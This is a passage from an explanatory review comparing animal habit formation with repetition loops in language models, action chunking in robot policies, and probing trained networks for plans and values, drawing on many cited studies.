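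Unlike a fixed habit, the recovered reward changes with the instructions in the prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model instructions for judging responses in different fields. It agreed with academic preferences 77% of the time when given the instructions for academic questions, but only 30% of the time when given those for entertainment. The model had learned to adjust its preferences to the prompt, as the clone of data set B does on a much smaller scale. This flexibility is a better reason to expect sensitivity to devaluation than the existence of a recoverable reward.

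### What reward-based fine-tuning adds

In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model learns from its own responses instead of demonstrations. Training lowers the probability of responses that score worse than expected, whereas cloning never directly lowers the probability of a demonstrated action. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the usual effect of reinforcement learning as a slight shift of the pretrained distribution towards responses with higher reward.

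The size of the shift depends on the temperature τ in Schulman and colleagues' formula, which adds the difference in reward, divided by τ, to the old logit gap. If the clone of data set A, which presses 95% of the time, is fine-tuned at a temperature of 1 with a reward of −1 for pressing and 0 for the alternative, the gap falls from 2.9 to 1.9, and the clone still presses 87% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap falls to −7.1, and the clone almost never presses.

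Even a large shift may not make the clone sensitive to devaluation. If the pellet is unwanted throughout fine-tuning, the network can stop pressing by lowering *b*, without learning to use the signal, and it might then not press even when the pellet is wanted. If the pellet is always wanted, *u* stays at zero and *c* cannot change, so more reward for pressing only strengthens the old response. The signal gains a reliable influence of its own only if fine-tuning includes both cases and rewards pressing in only one.

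## Repetition loops in language models

A language model generates each token from its context, which contains the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The context therefore keeps a record of what the model has done, even though the model's weights stay fixed. If the model writes the same sentence twice, the context holds two copies, and a third often becomes more likely. Some models keep repeating the sentence until the context is full.

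*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) credits Ari Holtzman and colleagues with noticing this feedback in 2019. It is most common under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the rate is about 0.02%. A model that simply matched its demonstrators' frequencies should rarely do it either.

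### What each repetition adds

Xu and colleagues trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103. They then gave it a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability that it assigned to each word of each copy. For a copy that follows *n* earlier ones, the average is

TP(n) = (1/L) Σ p(word l | n earlier copies and the first l − 1 words of this copy)

where L is the number of words in the sentence. If the sentence is "I love oranges", TP(0) includes the probability of "oranges" after "I love", and TP(1) includes its probability after "I love oranges. I love". The researchers did this for 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words.

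After one earlier copy of a sentence, more than 90% of the words were more probable than they had been the first time. With further copies, the average probability and the share of words that greedy decoding would have picked both rose until they reached a ceiling. The random strings showed the same effect, so a sentence doesn't need to make sense for repetition to make it more probable. Ordinary sentences started out more probable, and their probability rose faster and reached a higher level. Greedy decoding produces sentences with a high starting probability, so a model is especially likely to repeat its own output.

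The curve resembles the habit strength curve but rises much faster. In the running example, where the learning rate is 0.01, a rat needs 69 presses to reach a habit strength of one half.

### Loops in recent models

Larger models and better training data made loops less severe, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several openly available reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. A response counted as looping if it contained the same stretch of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

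Two versions of Qwen had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. Under greedy decoding, the version with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and the version with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, also trained by imitation, looped in 30% of its responses, while the model it imitated looped in 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in what the smaller model learned. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). A light round of reinforcement learning made little difference to looping in the one family where they could compare models with and without it.

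Loops become rarer if the model sometimes writes a token other than the most probable one. Developers control how often this happens by setting a sampling temperature when the model generates text. This is separate from the temperature τ used in training. At higher sampling temperatures, looping largely disappeared, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for loops where they are most likely. Their test, LoopBench, has 700 problems, such as long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They compared it with AIME 2025, which comes from the same competition as the problems Pipis and colleagues used. The results below come from a moderate sampling setting for the open models and the default setting for the others, rather than from greedy decoding.

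| Model | Responses that loop, AIME 2025 | Responses that loop, LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 0% | 4.7% |

In the last two models, nearly all the loops were runs of digits rather than repeated statements. These were leading models in 2025, and they still looped sometimes, mainly on problems that researchers had chosen to provoke loops. Their successors may loop less.

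Agents that act over many turns show a milder form of repetition. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that such agents imitate their own earlier responses as if these were examples to follow. It compared actions in identical states and found that a longer context made the imitation stronger.

### How a loop starts and deepens

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but something else has to cause the first repetition. Pipis and colleagues studied that cause by training a small network to find a route through a graph. The route leads from the start to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. Each step in the training demonstrations moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3.

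Going back is easy to learn, because the start is always the same within a problem. Choosing the right branch is hard. Suppose the easy action has probability *p* in the demonstrations and the network can't tell the correct branch from the others among *n*. The best it can do is give each branch a probability of

(1 − p)/n

With *p* at 0.3 and five branches, this is 0.14, so greedy decoding always goes back, even though the demonstrators usually went forward. The trained network did get stuck between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of problems, whereas choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

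In a version of this task whose demonstrations sometimes explored wrong branches, the network's probability of going back stayed about the same however often it had already done so. When the researchers replaced one training example in 1,000 with a trace that only went back and forth, the probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued.

A simplified calculation shows why so few examples are enough. Suppose one text in 1,000 always goes back and the rest do so 30% of the time, independently at each visit. After *n* returns in a row, the probability of another is

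(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3ⁿ⁺¹) / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3ⁿ)

The probability of another return starts at 0.30 and rises to 0.50 after five returns and 0.996 after ten. Each return is evidence that the text is one of the rare loops, because other texts seldom return so many times in a row. A network that had learned the data perfectly would therefore show self-reinforcement too.

In the habit-strength update, an action always strengthens itself, but in these networks training determines whether repetition strengthens or weakens a response. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on sentences repeated many times, with a penalty that taught it to make each copy less probable than the last. The model then repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text no worse.

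Some persistence doesn't depend on the network's own output. In another version of the graph task, all five branches were equally good first choices. Under greedy decoding, the network ranked the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. It ranked the same branch second on 60%, and having taken a branch before can't explain this, because the network never took its second-ranked branch.

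### Copying what came next

A language model finds and continues a repetition already in its context in large part through attention heads, components that select earlier positions and bring information from them to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type called an induction head, which completes patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the context and A now appears again, an induction head makes B more probable.

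Suppose the context is "The rat pressed the lever. The rat". An earlier layer has added information to each token's position about the token before it, so the position of "pressed" records that it followed "rat". At the second "rat", the induction head attends to that position and raises the logit of "pressed". Once the model has written "pressed", the same process raises the logit of "the", and so on to the end of the sentence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that the match needn't be exact, which lets the heads extend patterns as well as copy them.

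If the context contains ten copies of the sentence, the search finds ten matches, all followed by "pressed". The search works the same way whether or not writing the sentence did any good. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that induction heads come to dominate the logits during a loop and outweigh the other heads, so that almost all the probability falls on a single token.

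Induction heads are only part of the explanation. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and let them continue by greedy decoding. The continuation repeated itself in 82% of cases. Mahaut and Franzon then presented each repeated sequence twice, so that the model would produce the same repetition by copying. The probability of the sequence rose with every cycle in both conditions, but the model's confidence was high from the start in the natural loops and grew only gradually in the copied ones.

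The attention heads also behaved differently in the two conditions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads promoted repetition in both, but in the natural loops they became fully active only after the context contained two identical sequences. Another head strongly promoted repetition in the natural loops and reduced it in the copied ones. Perhaps one mechanism starts a natural loop and the copying mechanism contributes once there is something to copy. Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution to the output without switching any heads off, so their results don't establish which heads are necessary for a loop.

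In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) tested whether switching off neurons reduces repetition. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and looked for neurons that were more active in the 30 tokens after a repetition began than in the 30 before. The neurons with the largest increases were mainly in the middle and final layers. In 100 new texts per model, setting these neurons to zero from the point where repetition began reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had less effect. Most of the loops therefore had other causes, or other parts of the model could sustain them when these neurons were off.

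Adding activity to the same neurons made models repeat themselves in texts that had contained no repetition. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then began to copy text from before the intervention, as if the neurons had turned on copying in general. But adding activity to random neurons also produced many loops, so repetition may partly be a general effect of disturbing the network.

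In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into many separate features, which can be easier to interpret than individual neurons. They scored repetition from 0, when no word recurs, to 1, when every word does. On questions that ask for long lists, amplifying the repetition features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the score from 0.28 to 0.62, while amplifying other features left it at 0.29. Suppressing the repetition features lowered it to 0.19.

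The rise in repetition is weaker evidence than the fall, because the researchers had selected these features for producing high scores when amplified. The fall was small on ordinary questions, where there was little repetition to remove. *LoopGuard* (2026) still describes the persistence of loops as one of the less understood parts of the problem.

### The most frequent button

Repeating a sentence brings no reward, so text loops can't show whether a model would pass up a better reward to repeat itself. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma 2 models in a game with ten buttons, each with its own average payoff. The prompt listed earlier presses and their rewards, and the model chose the next button.

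The researchers wrote these histories themselves, starting with two to ten random button presses and then repeating the last press up to 100 more times. They classed a model's choice as "greedy" if it was the button with the best average reward so far, and as "frequent" if it was the most common one. Choices that met both criteria counted as greedy, so a choice was "frequent" only if another button in the model's context had a higher average reward.

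The 2-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button 96% of the time, and its confidence in that choice rose as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model chose it only 14% of the time, and its confidence fell with repetition. The larger model's fault was instead that it usually settled on the best button it had seen and left others untried.

Schmied and colleagues compare the smaller model's bias with that of copycat robots, and suspect that it comes from training on recorded text. They fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning, letting it reason in its own words and rewarding it for the points it then earned. The share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35% when the context contained up to ten repetitions, but such choices remained common when it contained many.

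After fine-tuning, the model's choices shifted mostly towards trying other buttons. Choices that were neither frequent nor greedy rose from 8% to 35%, which means greedy choices rose from about 22% to about 30%. This shift makes sense in a game where some of the best buttons may be untried, but it means that less repetition does not prove the model paid more attention to outcomes.

### A habit kept in the context

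These results support value-free repetition. A response becomes more likely because it has occurred before, the effect grows with the number of repetitions, and the smallest Gemma model kept choosing a button that gave a lower reward than another. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models stuck to their previous answer in a conversation about as strongly whether that answer was good or bad. However, that study used another language model to rate the strength of the effect on a three-point scale, and a model that sticks to a bad answer may have no sign that it was bad.

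A repetition loop differs most from an animal's habit in where it is stored. Each press changes the rat, so its habit is still there the next day. In a language model with frozen weights, the repetitions exist only in the context, so a new conversation starts with the probabilities the model had before the loop.

| | Habit in the weights | Habit in the context |
|---|---|---|
| What holds the record | Connections that training has changed | The text the model is reading |
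| How quickly it builds | Usually over many updates | Sometimes after one repetition |
| Whose repetitions count | Those in the training data | Any in the context, including ones a user wrote |
| In a fresh context | Remains | Disappears |
| How to remove it | Further training | Delete the repetitions or start again |

The weights still matter because they determine how the model responds to repetitions. In this respect they resemble the rat's learning rule, while the context resembles its habit strengths. Pipis and colleagues took text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before falling into a loop and gave it to the model's teacher, which continued the text without getting stuck. Similarly, reinforcement fine-tuning changed how the small Gemma model responded to the same repetitive history. A context habit could also become a lasting one if developers later trained a model on transcripts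 of its own loops, because the pretraining loss would strengthen those responses in the weights.

The third row of the table shows another difference from Miller and colleagues' model, in which an animal's own actions build its habits. Xu and colleagues wrote the repetitions into the context themselves, as did Schmied and colleagues, and the language models continued repetitions they had not produced. This is closer to imitating whatever the text shows than to acting from a habit of the agent's own.

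The button game also does not show whether the small model ignored reward or gave it too little weight. The repeated button was always the last one in the history, so recency could explain part of the effect. A better test would fix the sequence of presses and change only the rewards. For example, the history could contain 50 presses of a blue button and 10 of a red one, in mixed order. Each red press would always earn 0.5 points, while each blue press would earn 1 point in one version of the history, 0 in another and −1 in a third.

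If reward doesn't affect the model's choice, its probability of choosing blue will be the same in all three versions. If the probability falls as blue gets worse, reward has some influence, even if blue is still the most likely choice. The experimenter can give every version to the same frozen model and read these probabilities directly. The experimenter would also need to ask the model which button has earned more on average, to rule out the possibility that it can't tell.

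A devaluation test would leave the original rewards in place and add a final line stating that pressing blue now loses a point. A model could respond to that line without using the 50 recorded rewards, because following a plain statement is easier than averaging a long list. Only the version with changed rewards tests whether the outcomes of past presses affect the model's tendency to repeat them.

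## Robot policies that commit to several actions at once

A language model caught in a repetition loop still reads its whole context before it writes each token. Most recent robot policies, by contrast, observe less often than they act. They take in one observation, output a block of future actions, and carry out some or all of the block before observing again.

Robotics researchers call the block an action chunk. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, took the term from psychology and neuroscience. Their system learned by behaviour cloning to open a condiment cup or slot a battery into a remote control, from about 50 demonstrations of each task. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), from the same year, describes a policy that generates its actions by refining random noise, as Habi's planner does. Nearly every large robot policy since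 then has used chunks, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*

### One look, many actions

A robot need not execute every action in the chunk that its policy predicts. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, call the number of predicted actions the prediction horizon, H, and the number executed before the next chunk begins the execution horizon, s. They worked with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It predicts 50 actions at a time, each lasting 20 milliseconds. By default, the robot executes the first 25, stops while the model computes the next chunk, and then continues.

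If the robot executes all 50 actions and someone cancels the task just after the camera takes its picture, the robot carries on for up to a second, because nothing in the chunk depends on what happened after the picture. With 25 actions, the limit is half a second, plus the roughly 0.09 seconds that π0.5 needed to compute the chunk.

The robot doesn't use new observations to revise the actions it has committed to, but it still uses feedback to carry them out. In Zhao and colleagues' system, each action is a set of target positions for the joints, and the motors correct their movement to reach them.

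Predicting more actions than the robot will execute can help. *When to Switch* (2026) describes a simulation in which two models did better when they predicted 40 actions and executed the first 20 than when they predicted only 20. This is likely because errors grow towards the end of a chunk, and the robot discarded those later predictions.

### Why committing helps

Zhao and colleagues trained separate policies for different chunk lengths and tested them on two simulated tasks, passing a cube between two arms and inserting a peg into a socket. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, then dipped slightly at 200 and 400. They suggested that chunking helps by reducing compounding errors and by coping better with irregularities in human demonstrations.

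Errors compound when a small mistake moves the arm to a position that the demonstrations did not cover, where the policy's next prediction is worse. A policy that predicts one action at a time makes 400 decisions in a 400-step task. With chunks of 100 actions it makes only four, so it has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes.

Demonstrators might also differ in how they pass an obstacle, some going left and others right. If both were equally common and the robot chose a side afresh at each step, with nothing in view to show which way it had started, it would choose the same side ten times in a row only once in 512 attempts on average. With a chunk of ten actions, it chooses a side once for all ten steps.

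Pauses cause a similar difficulty. In one of Lazzati and colleagues' tasks, the demonstrators reached a drawer handle and waited for several steps before pulling. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so it may wait too long or pull too early. A chunk can contain both the wait and the pull, so chunking is also a partial remedy for the inertia problem in cloned drivers.

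Lazzati and colleagues doubted that the robot has to commit to a block of actions to get these benefits. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step but from an observation made several steps earlier. They also tried choosing the delay at random for each step. The table gives success rates in percent on two sets of simulated tasks, with the best chunk length or delay for each.

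| Tasks | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero, 10 tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic, Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic, Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Old observations help with compounding errors because they come from before the robot drifted so far. Lazzati and colleagues analysed a worst case with smooth, predictable physics. If the policy uses the current state, a small error can grow in proportion to 2^H over a task of H steps. With chunks of k actions, or a delay of k steps, the bound is (k + 1)^(H/k), provided the policy also predicts later actions accurately. For 100 steps and k = 10, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰. Real robots do far better than either figure, but chunks and delays improve the bound equally.

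The Tool Hang results show that a fixed delay did not account for all of the gain from chunking. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from many earlier observations, so Lazzati and colleagues compare it to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are more reliable than one model's. Random delays use all these predictions without executing a chunk, and they recovered most of the remaining gain. They also matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm.

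Those robots took 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies could no longer match chunking, and performance improved considerably when the researchers treated each group of five actions as a single action. A person controlling a robot doesn't make 50 separate decisions a second, so neighbouring actions belong together. Committing to a block of actions seems to matter over about a tenth of a second. Over longer stretches, much of the benefit of chunking apparently comes from using old observations and varied predictions, and the robot's commitment is a side effect.

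### What committing costs

Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, measured the cost in a simulated pushing task by adding random disturbances to the robot's actions.

| Success rate (%) | No noise | Noise level 1.0 | Noise level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute chunks without looking | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| Compute a new chunk after every action | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |

The best number of actions to execute at once depends on the environment. The robot did better ignoring new observations when there was no noise, but it needed them when there was. Liu and colleagues also ran a simpler simulation, in which a demonstrator walked along a line and paused for several steps in the middle. Policies that executed ten actions at a time reproduced the pauses perfectly when every step forward succeeded. When 20% of steps failed, the best policy executed five at a time, and when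 40% failed, the best policy made a new observation after each action.

### Looking more often

A robot that computes a new chunk of actions after every action reacts quickly but may keep switching between plans. Zhao and colleagues smoothed out this switching by having their policy predict a chunk at every step and averaging the predictions that overlap. Several chunks contain a prediction for the present moment, and the robot executes a weighted average of these, with the most weight on the oldest. Averaging raised their system's success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

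But the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If the old chunk goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, the average may run into it. Averaging did poorly in Black and colleagues' simulations of throwing, catching and balancing, even with no computing delay.

Liu and colleagues' method instead chooses one chunk at every step from a batch that the policy samples, 16 in most of the simulations. It favours a chunk that stays close to the previous plan, resembles the trained policy's other samples and differs from an undertrained version's samples. In the noisy pushing task, this raised the success rate from 38.3% to 45.3% at noise level 1.0, but roughly doubled computing time.

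With either method, a large network still needs time to compute a chunk. Black and colleagues' real-time chunking starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. The robot will have carried out some of the old actions by the time the new chunk is ready, so the algorithm keeps those fixed and generates the rest to fit, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture.

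The old plan also influences actions that the robot could still change. Suppose the network begins a new chunk every 25 actions, and the robot carries out six actions while the network computes it. Black and colleagues' formula gives the old plan a weight of 1 for those six actions, 0.88 for the seventh, 0.19 for the 16th, and 0 after the 25th. The robot therefore changes course gradually, even when the new observation calls for quite different actions.

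On six real tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match, real-time chunking completed more work per minute than stopping between chunks. The advantage was statistically significant when the researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, and the delays did not slow real-time chunking down. Under the same delays, two versions of averaging made the robot shake so much that they triggered its safety stop.

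Other researchers vary the length of the chunk. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models still use a fixed length and proposes setting it from the entropy of the predicted actions, a measure of their uncertainty. *Knowing When to Stop* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's attention to the observation. As the policy predicts further ahead, its attention spreads over more of the image and its errors grow, so the robot takes a new observation when the spread is wide. This method improved average success over fixed lengths in simulation and on real robots.

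### A value for the whole block

The policies so far imitate demonstrators. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, instead attach a value to each chunk. For a chunk of h actions, written a₁…a_h, that begins in state s and ends in state s′, their critic learns from the update

Q(s, a₁…a_h) ← r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(h−1)r_h + γ^h Q(s′, next chunk)

where the arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right.

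In the lever task, a chunk could contain both pressing the lever and entering the tray. The chunk's value then changes as quickly as in the one-step version of the task, so it changes faster than a separate value for pressing would. This is true both when the agent first learns about the pellets and when it learns that they have become worthless.

Crediting a single action with the next h rewards would be just as fast but could mislead the agent. Suppose its old data include a trial in which it pressed twice and got nothing. That trial would lower the value of the first press, even though the press would have led to a reward if the agent had then entered the tray. A critic for chunks assigns separate values to "press, press" and "press, enter".

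*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that chunk values can still be wrong if the recorded actions depended on what happened partway through. Suppose the dispenser fails on 10% of presses, and the data come from an agent that checks the tray after pressing and enters only if it finds a pellet. Every "press, enter" in its records ends with a pellet, so the chunk's value goes to 1. An agent that executes the chunk without checking will earn only 0.9 on average. Dezfouli and Balleine's model of chunk formation corrects for the same problem.

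Li, Park and Levine also let the critic and the policy use different lengths. The critic evaluates long chunks, which speeds up learning, while the policy outputs only the beginning of a chunk and can then get a new observation. A second critic estimates the value of each beginning, assuming the best continuation follows. This method beat earlier ones on the six hardest environments of a benchmark in which agents learn from recorded data to reach specified goals.

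Chunking does not automatically help reinforcement learning. Li, Zhou and Levine had to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and a version that output five-action chunks without this constraint performed poorly. *SEAR* (2026) also reports unsatisfying results from adding chunks to a policy without other changes.

### Robot chunks and animal chunks

In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, an animal learns which actions to join into a sequence by weighing the time saved against the loss from not checking its situation between actions. In most robots, the designer sets the number of actions in a sequence before training, and it stays the same throughout. If chunking causes a robot's insensitivity to devaluation, extra training should therefore not make the insensitivity last longer, even though overtraining produces it in rats.

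A fixed chunk also stays intact when performance drops. In Liu and colleagues' noisy task, the robot's success rate when acting without looking fell from 64% to 13%, but it kept executing its chunks as before. In Dezfouli and Balleine's model, a large enough fall in average reward would have broken the chunk up.

Adaptive methods come closer to the animal rule, since uncertain predictions suggest that not looking could lead to mistakes. But neither entropy nor the spread of attention measures reward, so these methods don't balance the risk against the value of the time saved. For example, doubling the reward for a task would not lengthen the chunks. Lazzati and colleagues cite another method in which a policy learns the chunk length by reinforcement learning, so reward does influence the length.

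| | Dezfouli and Balleine's animal | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the length? | Practice | Usually the designer, sometimes a rule that runs during the task |
| What forms or dissolves chunks? | Loss from not looking, compared with the value of time saved | Nothing if the length is fixed; usually uncertainty if it adapts |
| What chooses the next chunk? | A planner that considers where it leads | A cloned policy, or one trained on chunk values |

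The last row matters most for devaluation. In the animal account, the choice of chunk is goal-directed even though the steps inside it are not. A robot's choice of chunk may involve no prediction of outcomes. A cloned policy outputs whatever the demonstrators tended to do next, and a chunk value is a cached value that covers several actions. Models such as π0.5 receive an instruction, and some policies receive a goal, so changing either could alter the next chunk. The policy will respond appropriately only if it learned during training what the change means, as with the signal in data set B.

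### What happens at the next boundary

Suppose a policy has learned to stop when it sees a cancellation signal, but executes a chunk of several actions between observations. If the signal appears partway through a chunk, the robot finishes the chunk and then stops. With chunks of 25 actions lasting 20 milliseconds each, the wait is up to half a second, and a quarter of a second on average, ignoring computing time. Chunking therefore makes the robot insensitive to the signal only until the current chunk ends.

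If the robot is still pressing the lever a minute after the signal appeared, commitment to a chunk explains at most the first half-second, because the robot has had about 100 chances to respond since then. Its observations may not include the signal, or its training may never have taught it what the signal means. If its policy chooses chunks by their stored values, those values may be out of date. It may also have acquired pressing the lever as an intrinsic goal.

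A rat's chunk can cause errors for much longer than the robot's half-second, because the rat's planner may keep selecting the chunk based on an out-of-date stored value. The robot's half-second corresponds only to a slip of action, which is the completion of a chunk already begun. A robot trained on chunk values could make both errors, but only the error caused by the stored value would continue after the chunk ends.

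The boundary is less sharp when the robot blends old and new chunks. In the next table, each action is assumed to last 20 milliseconds, and times are measured from when the signal appears. They include computing time only for real-time chunking.

| How the robot executes its actions | First response to the signal | Old plan's direct influence ends |
|---|---|---|
| 25 actions, then a new observation | 0 to 0.5 seconds | At the first response |
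| Average of overlapping 50-action chunks | Within 0.02 seconds, but very slight | After about 1 second |
| Real-time chunking, new chunk every 25 actions | 0.12 to 0.62 seconds | After 0.5 to 1 second |
| Fixed delay of 10 actions | After about 0.2 seconds | At the first response |

A robot that averages its predictions looks at every step, yet it takes as long to stop following the old plan as one that executes all 50 actions without looking. Half a second after the signal, half of the predictions in the average still come from before it, and these older predictions get more weight.

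The delayed policy has no chunk boundaries, so its lag is the same whenever the signal arrives, whereas with ordinary chunks the lag depends on how much of the chunk remains. An experimenter could therefore present the signal at different points in a chunk and see whether the response always comes at the boundary. The experimenter could also have the robot execute 5 actions at a time instead of 25, using the same trained policy. If chunking causes the persistence, the persistence should then end within a tenth of a second. No comparable test exists for rats, because experimenters can't shorten a rat's chunks at will.

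Liu and colleagues' tests with moving objects come close to giving a robot new information partway through a chunk. One robot had to put an object into a cup that a person was moving, and another had to pick up a cup that someone was pulling on a string. In the second task, choosing among sampled chunks succeeded at least twice as often as the other methods. But the robots only had to notice that the cup had moved, and it was still worth reaching. A devaluation test would cancel the task while leaving the cup in place.

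Such a test would need one more control, because a chunk's effects can outlast it. In half a second, an arm may have closed its gripper and begun to lift. If every demonstration that reached this position went on to finish the task, a cloned policy may finish it too, even though it would have stopped if the signal had come earlier. The experimenter should also start the robot in that position with the signal already on. If the robot still finishes the task, its response to the position is enough to explain the persistence without an unfinished chunk.

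## Looking for values inside trained networks

Starting a robot halfway through a task shows which observations are enough to keep it going, but not what its network computes from them. Researchers can study that computation by recording the activity of every unit in the network and changing any of it, which neuroscientists cannot do with a rat.

### What each account predicts

If a habit is a cached value, the network should contain a quantity that increases with expected reward, and changing that quantity should change what the network does. The quantity should be higher for a lever that delivers two pellets than for a lever that delivers one, even if the network presses both every time. It should not change when the experimenter tells the network that pellets are now worthless.

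If habits form through repetition alone, the network should contain action tendencies that grow stronger with practice and are not influenced by any quantity that scales with reward. Policies trained by plain policy gradients are harder to classify, because their action tendencies depend on reward but need not encode how much reward an action brings.

To execute a chunk, a network must track its position in the sequence of actions. That position should determine the next action even when a new observation favors a different one. A network that has no memory and outputs one action at a time can track its position only if the observation reveals it. When a robot executes 25 actions from one network output, the program that runs the robot commits it to the sequence, so a probe of the network would not find that commitment.

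Goal-directed control requires a representation of the outcome that an action leads to and another of what that outcome is worth now. The network need not search step by step to use them. In the successor representation, an agent stores M(s, s′), the discounted number of times it expects to be in state s′ after starting in state *s*. The value of *s* is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

where r(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum runs over all states. In the running example, a trained rat at the empty tray expects to obtain one pellet, so M is 1 for that outcome. When the pellet's worth falls from 1 to 0, the value falls to 0 too, although the rat has not touched the lever. If pressing stops producing pellets, however, M is out of date and the rat has to relearn it. Fox and Loewenstein mention this representation as a case where a mathematical transformation can read out a value directly. A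 probe might do the same, so finding a value with a probe does not establish that the network computes one.

### Reading a plan and then changing it

The activity of a network layer is a list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

reading = w · h + b

The experimenter chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit states where the correct answer is known, then tests the probe on states that were not used to fit it. If the probe works, the experimenter alters the activity along the same direction, replacing *h* with *h* + *cw*, and lets the rest of the network run. This changes the reading by *c* times the squared length of *w*. If *w* has length 2, setting *c* to −0.25 lowers the reading by 1. The experimenter then checks whether the agent acts as if the quantity itself had changed.

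*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent learned without a model of its environment. Its recurrent network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

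The researchers guessed that a planner would represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers for one square and predicted up, down, left, right or never. Trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 games from other levels, these probes were much more accurate than probes that received the board itself. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could predict the agent's next moves from the board alone.

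The readings also improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation. The agent was apparently refining a plan. To test whether the plan controlled its moves, the researchers built 400 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, either walking to the boxes (200 levels) or pushing a box (200 levels). They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction of movement at the start of the long one.

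| Change made in the final layer | Long route taken, trained probes | Long route taken, random probes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, which were about the same size as the trained ones, made the agent take the longer route in more than a quarter of levels. A change in behaviour after an intervention therefore means little without a random-vector control.

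The result is strong evidence that a network can learn to plan from ordinary reinforcement learning, so model-free training alone does not show that an agent acts from habit. The agent also seemed to revise its plans when the researchers made walls appear or disappear, unlike an animal running a chunk. But the probes measured where the agent and the boxes would go, not what a box on a target was worth. The researchers never devalued the targets, so the agent might plan just as skilfully towards a target that had lost its value.

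### Quantities that rise and fall with value

A probe for value is harder to interpret than a probe for movement, because many other quantities change along with value, including progress toward the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the end, the value is 0.39 when the agent has ten actions left and 1 when it has one left. A probe that detected only the number of remaining actions would therefore predict value perfectly. The gradual change in striatal activity that Vandaele and colleagues saw during a run of presses could reflect either value or progress. Doubling the reward would separate the two, since it doubles the value without changing the number of presses.

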